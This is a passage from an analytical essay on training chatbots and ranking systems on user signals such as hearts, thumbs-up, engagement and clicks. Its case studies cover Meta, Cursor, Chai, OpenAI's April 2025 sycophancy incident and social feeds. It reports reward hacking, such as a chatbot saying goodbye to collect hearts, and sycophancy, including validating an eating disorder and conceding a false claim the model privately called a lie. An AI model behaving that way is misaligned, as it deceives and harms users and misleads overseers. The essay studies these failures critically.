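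Jackson and colleagues accept that a model trained on a live product has more to exploit, including faults in data collection and in the reward code. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A simulation just gives a cheating model a higher score, while real users who are trying to get something done will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor's own example only partly supports this argument. The company caught the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate, and a programmer who got an unnecessary question probably just answered it. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in doubt.

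GitHub originally tuned Copilot, its code-completion assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Programmers complained that Copilot didn't meet their needs, a problem the acceptance rate hadn't revealed. GitHub now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. A later round of reinforcement learning produced overlong completions full of unnecessary comments, which GitHub then penalised.

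I expect Cursor's argument to hold when users can see a failure soon and react in a way that the company records. If an edit crashes the program, the programmer will probably delete it. But an edit that opens a security hole may stay in the code for months and count as a success. Similarly, the simulated customers whose bookings had failed gave good ratings because they couldn't see the error.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

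Training the Meta AI chatbot on users' reactions went wrong even though users could see every reply they were rating. Han and colleagues tested three versions on real users: a baseline that gave no weight to predicted hearts, a moderate version with a weight of 0.1 and an aggressive one with a weight of 0.3. Each answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one.

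Only about 1,000 replies in a million got a heart originally, so these gains amount to 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts. The larger gain is big enough that this hardly matters.

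Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had also given the most hearts in the training data. The heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the researchers thought it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

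The average score from the helpfulness reward model fell from 1.53 to 1.46 in the moderate version and 1.28 in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues describe these as drops of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on this scale because only the differences between scores count. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07) and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25). I'd call the first loss small and the second noticeable.

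On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one. One likely reason is that users rarely give hearts to refusals, even correct ones. Filtering such examples out of the heart data had little effect, so the researchers relied on the safety reward instead. Their introduction describes the trained models as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favorable to the aggressive version.

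In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye in consecutive turns.

Han and colleagues list the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat itself like this. But it used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one of their examples, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice to chat and wishes the user a wonderful day.

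Hearts were chosen partly because they correlate with retention, but people seem unlikely to return to a chatbot that keeps ending conversations. The correlation may simply arise because people who are fond of the chatbot both give hearts and come back. Training can increase the number of hearts without making users any fonder of the chatbot. The published A/B results don't cover retention, and Han and colleagues leave training on retention or trust to future work.

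### What a reaction records

Users leave a heart on a reply only if they like it and bother to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats liking and reacting as separate variables, so a missing heart can mean either that the user disliked the reply or that they never react to anything.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the goodbyes. Suppose users like half of all replies and give a heart to 0.2% of the ones they like, so that 0.1% of all replies get a heart, as at Meta. Suppose also that they like goodbyes just as often, but give a heart to 0.4% of the goodbyes they like. Goodbyes would then get hearts twice as often as the average reply, even though users like them no more often, and a model trained on hearts would say goodbye more.

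Missing feedback also weakens Cursor's argument. A user irritated by a premature goodbye will usually do nothing, as will a mildly satisfied user, so a lack of response doesn't show whether the user was satisfied. The version with the most obvious hacking received the most hearts, and the researchers found the hacking by examining replies.

The team behind Meta's AI characters found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict these ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave many thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues link this pattern to the sycophancy OpenAI reported in ChatGPT. Rates of positive feedback differed so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that the predictor could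 score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. The predictor also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictors are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

Training on heart reactions at Meta roughly halved follow-up questions, while Cursor's reward made Composer ask too many clarifying questions. Neither incentive depended on whether the user needed to be asked.

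### Balancing several rewards

The standard remedy is to combine the user signal with other rewards and keep its weight low. In an invented example, a useful reply scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a cheerful goodbye scores 1.3 and 1.0. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, the useful reply totals 1.07 and the goodbye 1.01. Raising the weight on hearts to 0.3 puts the goodbye ahead by 1.21 to 1.11, so a modest change in weight can change which behaviour training favours.

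Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit over-optimisation. It worked because they had a separate helpfulness score and read enough replies to notice the goodbyes. Without a check like these, a company would see only that hearts increase with the weight, and 0.3 would look like the best of the three weights.

A weighted sum also lets a high enough heart score make up for any loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest a constraint under which the heart score would count only if the reply is already helpful enough. In the invented example, a minimum helpfulness score of 1.4 would rule out the goodbye, whatever the weight on the heart score. Their actual set-up was looser than a weighted sum because each reward had its own set of prompts, so a goodbye in answer to a heart prompt apparently lost no reward for being unhelpful.

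I think a constraint would be a clear improvement, but it would have the same blind spots as the helpfulness model, including any bias towards flattery.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model mainly on simulated coding tasks, with extra rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for habits such as leaving its to-do lists unfinished. During training, the model started writing long chains of reasoning into code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watches for such behaviour and occasionally adds a reward to counter it.

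For Composer 2.5, Cursor also targets individual mistakes, because one mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. For that turn only, it then trains the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as it gives with it. This can correct a specific habit without disturbing the rest of the reward, but someone has to recognise the habit as a mistake first.

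### Keeping people talking

Makers of companion chatbots often measure success by engagement itself, and no crash or failed test reveals a bad reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early published example from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The underlying model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Chai fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.

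Chai trained a small reward model on past conversations instead of retraining the chatbot on user signals. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and Chai showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing the best of four is very light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 0.64. Yet conversations became 51% longer when the reward model was trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would carry on talking.

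The researchers then tested three versions of the reward model on new users for 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the last predicted both. The table shows the changes relative to having no reward model:

| Reward model's target | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
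|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Longer conversations were evidently not the main reason people came back. Selecting replies that users wouldn't reject barely lengthened conversations but had about twice the effect on retention. This is mildly encouraging. Asking for a new reply is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction, so the result suggests that retention depends on the quality of replies as well as on whatever keeps people typing. "Engagement" is also not a single target, since a company that trained for conversation length alone would have picked the version with the smallest gain in retention.

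Users gave the top star rating to 84% of the messages they rated, so the ratings carried little information. A reward model trained to predict them had no clear effect on conversation length. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk longer and come back more often are enjoying themselves. They didn't ask users whether the app had made them happier or lonelier, or what they would otherwise have done with the time. The paper is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of one result, so I wouldn't put much weight on its exact figures.

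Meta's trials with AI characters are larger and more recent. Nie and colleagues released eight versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth. Some of the growth came from new features, such as characters sending pictures without being asked.

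The exception was version 12, which shows over-optimisation in a live product. Before release, Meta checks how often a reward model scores the new version's replies higher than the old version's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta released it, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for about 60%, with 65% as the limit.

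Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions, and the team suspected they made it seem inauthentic. But emoji use had already jumped in version 11, and that version raised depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain version 12's failure.

Meta could catch this failure because it could measure its target, engagement, directly. If engagement had stopped matching what was good for users, Meta would have counted the same test results as a success.

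Some of the other changes probably benefited users. Between versions 2 and 8, the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and over the whole project needless refusals in real conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Other abilities got worse. Version 7, the last before launch, scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model it came from. That may be a reasonable trade, since people don't chat with fictional characters to get help with mathematics.

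More worryingly, Nie and colleagues didn't track sycophancy or how much users came to depend on a character, even though they describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being. Their main measures of the replies include positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachiness, which fell, but a warmer, less preachy character could also be more sycophantic and make users more dependent.

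### Clicks on ads

Advertisers use Meta's ad-writing tool, but the clicks that train its model come from people who see the ads. Jiang and colleagues tested the tool on 34,849 American advertisers over ten weeks in early 2024. Half had the version trained on clicks, and the rest had one trained only to imitate a curated set of ads.

The click-trained version raised advertisers' click-through rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the true gain could be tiny or twice the reported figure. Any gain is surprising because the reward model was only slightly better than chance at picking the better of two ads, but many weak predictions can together improve a model that trains on millions of examples.

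Part of the gain may come from advertisers producing more variations of their texts, rather than from better wording. Those with the new version created 18.5% more variations, but not more ads. Because Meta's delivery system prioritises whichever variation performs best, the extra variations could raise the click-through rate by themselves.

Over-optimisation appeared here too. Past a certain point in training, the reward kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from before the decline. They had trained only on ads written by people. They suggest that later versions could learn from the performance of the model's own ads and discover styles that no advertiser has tried. That would probably increase clicks, but it would also give the model new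 ways to get clicks without helping anyone.

Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks, not purchases. An ad that attracts curious people who buy nothing would count as a success. They say future training should consider creativity, obedience to the advertiser's instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but they don't include accuracy in that list.

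An advertiser must choose one of the tool's texts before Facebook shows it. This human check protects the advertiser from text that misdescribes the product embarrassingly, but it does much less to protect readers from text that oversells it. To find out whether the people who clicked were better off, Meta would have to track what happened after the click, for example by counting refunds or complaints about the advertiser.

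## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that training on users' ratings was part of the cause. The company published an unusually detailed post-mortem, and employees later told reporters several things it left out.

### Launch and rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, each combining many small training changes that engineers had first tested separately. April's changes included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, improvements to ChatGPT's memory of each user, and fresher data.

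The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and complaints started almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a test cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

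OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began the rollback the next day, so the update was live for about five days.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its first account, published that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its post-mortem of 2 May, it said the changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

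OpenAI called this an early assessment. The post-mortem includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

Changes that look harmless separately could do damage together. In an example with invented numbers, a model starts out equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward puts the candid answer 0.4 ahead, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the formula for optimal training, the model then gives the candid answer 98% of the time. A change that cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.25 lowers that share to 82%. Two such changes put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead and lower the candid share to 27%.

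OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. Results from offline tests, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now says was wrong.

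### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The post-mortem doesn't mention return visits specifically, only "usage patterns".

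The reporters also give a stronger version of the testers' objections. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told the company that HH felt off and was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the company would still have had more warning than "slightly off" suggests.

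Accounts of the cause also differ. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This explanation is simpler than the one in which several changes combined to cause the problem, though the two overlap.

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to GG anyway because reverting further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

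A *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 may help to explain why GG had the same fault. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, write that GPT-4o became sycophantic partly because OpenAI shifted from professional evaluations towards user feedback. ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People involved in the training told the newspaper that OpenAI called the method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the resulting model. Engineers therefore kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

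If that is right, users' preferences had already shaped much of the model's character before OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward in April. This is an inference, because OpenAI mentions side-by-side preferences in its post-mortem only as something it measures in A/B tests.

### A faulty reward

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained the model on the wrong signal. The company's statements and both newspaper reports support this. The result also resembles what happened at Meta, where training more heavily on heart reactions made a chatbot more cheerful and less helpful. Users noticed a sharp change between two versions of the same model released about a month apart, which suggests that something in the update caused it.

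But a reward can amplify a tendency it didn't create. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Those models didn't learn from live thumbs-up ratings, so the results can't rule out a large effect in ChatGPT. But they make it plausible that GPT-4o was fairly sycophantic before its users rated anything, and that removing one reward would not have eliminated the sycophancy.

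### A faulty launch rule

Even after training HH with a bad reward, OpenAI could have chosen not to release it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the incident both as reward hacking and as a decision to deploy despite recognised problems. The second charge is hard to dispute, because the company had qualitative evidence against the update and gave more weight to the A/B test.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this reward, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the training and the test. If users rate flattery highly, both will reward it, and a good test result will be weak evidence that the advice improved.

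HH also stood out among several candidates because people preferred it and came back to it. Choosing a model this way can favour flattery even when no reward does. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't show that both are too sycophantic. That may be why testing didn't catch GG in March.

### Commercial pressure

The remaining possible explanation is that OpenAI made both mistakes because it wanted more people to use ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* reports that current and former employees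 saw similarities to Meta's growth tactics in many of OpenAI's recent projects. An internal task force asked staff whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta".

The most quoted evidence comes from after the update. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach, which had significantly increased daily use. These targets can't have caused the April launch, but they show what the company valued later that year.

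Nobody in these reports describes an order to make ChatGPT more flattering or to release HH for the sake of revenue. The quick rollback doesn't show whether revenue was a motive, because public embarrassment harms the business as well as users. Commercial pressure is a plausible reason why return visits counted for so much in the A/B test, but the direct evidence for it in April is weaker than the evidence for a faulty reward or a faulty launch decision.

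The pressure is easier to see in what followed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Turley wrote in the October message that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took account of the wish for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. Warmth is hard to separate from flattery, although it need not lead to it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in an April 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

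### Harm to users

Most of the serious harm that reporters have linked to ChatGPT can't be attributed to this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases became known over many months, while HH was live for less than a week. Altman and other leaders had already begun to receive troubling emails from users in March.

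The cases also do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis and how often the person was only using it during one. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people out of 800 million, but some people in any population that large will have such symptoms without a chatbot.

In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have turned to ChatGPT more. Either explanation is a good reason to check who is coming back each day before treating daily use as a sign of benefit.

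### Launch gates and their limits

OpenAI's main remedy was to make models pass more checks before release. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for stopping a launch. It also committed to blocking releases on the basis of qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to block its release. The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

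A release gate can block a sycophantic model whatever caused the problem, which is a great advantage when nobody is sure of the cause. But its test can miss sycophantic versions, and the risk grows with the number of candidates a company makes. If a gate catches 90% of sycophantic versions and its errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten such versions will get through. A gate also needs an absolute standard, because a rule that a new model must be no more sycophantic than the last one would have accepted another version as sycophantic as GG.

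OpenAI also changed how it trains ChatGPT. In an August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and argued that people who get real help will choose to keep subscribing. That argument is reasonable when users can tell whether ChatGPT helped them, but much weaker when it has just confirmed a user's false belief.

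Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The improvement is large, but it is measured against a model already known to be sycophantic, and the card gives no absolute rate for real traffic.

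OpenAI still used user signals in GPT-5. It continuously trained the system's router, which chose the model that would answer, on signals such as users' preferences and their decisions to switch models, along with measured correctness.

Rewarding a model for a low sycophancy score trains it on another proxy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, acknowledges that the short-term improvement is real but raises the concern that such training will eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. If a company uses the same grader in training and in its pre-launch tests, those tests will miss any flattery the grader can't detect. The company can reduce this risk by keeping some tests, and preferably some human judges, out of training.

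OpenAI's later checks covered more than flattery. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company, which were introduced because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy. The card also says that the model should not encourage relationships that make users of any age dependent on it, and reports better scores on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18.

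### Sycophancy in later models

How much sycophancy remains depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found none in 22 of 24 combinations of model, short probe and prompting method, and concludes that the probes have become too easy. But one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also tested on a small sample of posts about personal disputes in which other people had judged the poster to be in the wrong. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it accepted the poster's framing half of the time.

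Long arguments are harder still. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who was wrong and would not give in. It could argue for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up asserting the user's false claim or stereotype as a general truth:

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
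|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For false claims, the figures include the 2–8% of cases in which the model never gave the right answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, although its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 turns. Few real users would argue this stubbornly, so the figures are stress-test results, not estimates of everyday behaviour. They matter most for people who spend hours pressing one idea on a chatbot, as some people in the newspaper's cases did.

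Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models. In 50–89% of the turns they analysed where these models gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the claim, but the reply left out the correction.

Evidence from ordinary use is patchier. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which it describes as exceptions among the subjects it examined. Gubailovsky (2026), in *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average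 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, since a model can be far less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still more sycophantic than earlier models.

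## Evidence from social feeds and shop rankings

Social networks and online shops were tuning software to increase engagement and profit long before chatbots were trained on thumbs-up ratings. Unlike chatbots, their ranking systems only choose among things that other people have written or made. But they reach billions of users, and leaked documents, audits and experiments have revealed a good deal about the effects of this tuning.

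When someone opens a feed, the ranking system predicts how likely that person is to react to each candidate post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{reaction } k)$$

In April 2023, Twitter used ten such predictions, including how likely a user was to reply to a tweet, retweet it, or spend at least two minutes on it. The company decides how much weight each prediction gets, and these weights can matter as much as the predictions.

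### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. In January 2018, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family, because research suggested that passive viewing was worse for well-being. He expected time on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that the company wanted to increase engagement as well as improve well-being.

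Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other. A weight meant to reward conversation can also reward arguments, as an example with invented probabilities shows. In a simplified feed that ranks posts by expected points, a holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reaction and a 0.5% chance of a comment scores 0.45. A provocative political post with chances of 3%, 6% and 2% scores 0.93. If every response counted for one point, the photo would score about twice as high as the political post.

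The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured.

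Publishers and politicians also changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. An A/B test on users would largely miss this effect, because users in both groups see posts by the same authors, who respond to the ranking that most of their audience gets.

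The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, but weaker evidence of how much anger the change caused. The Polish figure is one team's estimate. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula rewarded divisive material, but BuzzFeed had also lost traffic because of the change. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made the debate nastier under any algorithm.

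Staff proposed several fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the system expected people to keep commenting on and resharing as they spread. Facebook did this for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced the spread of false content. Staff thought a broader version would help users. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing one, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though Facebook had introduced the MSI metric partly for users' well-being.

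Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the company had a team to limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political content.

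*Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. A blogger's note on the newspaper report, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that Facebook eventually set the angry face to zero and that engagement did not suffer. If so, Facebook had gained little or nothing commercially from promoting posts that made people angry.

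### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Facebook's surveys suggested a gap between what people react to and what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured that gap on Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

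The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. If the ratings followed bell curves, a tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than one from the chronological feed roughly 63% of the time. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets. They felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier, so the algorithm seems to favour strong emotion in general, especially anger.

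The researchers also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so a company that looked only at time spent would have kept it and had no reason to suspect that users liked its selection of political tweets less.

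This audit compares two whole feeds, so it can't isolate the effect of the engagement weights. For example, the algorithm also brings in posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which may be angrier for other reasons. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. But a newer study supports the link to engagement. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of X, as Twitter is now called, that traced the mismatch between the feed and users' values to the feed's focus on engagement.

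Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common. People apparently want less hostility towards their own side but don't mind it towards the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

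So asking users what they want fixes one problem and may worsen another. It's also hard to do at scale, because few users answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. The experiment probably understates how good a feed based on what users say they want could be, because there were only 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

### Experiments that changed the feed

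Researchers have to change a feed to find out how it affects people, because an audit can only describe it. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

Turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people already using the algorithm, switching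 it off didn't significantly change either. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility between parties.

People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds even if they switched back. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may simply react differently, although adjusting for age, education and other known differences did not change the result. If the new follows do explain the result, the chronological feed in the Twitter audit was not a neutral baseline, because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, a limitation that Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

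The rightward shift may be unrelated to optimising for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects can depend on a platform owner's preferences, and Elon Musk already owned X. But the rightward lean seems to predate his ownership. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment by Twitter on about two million users, in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources.

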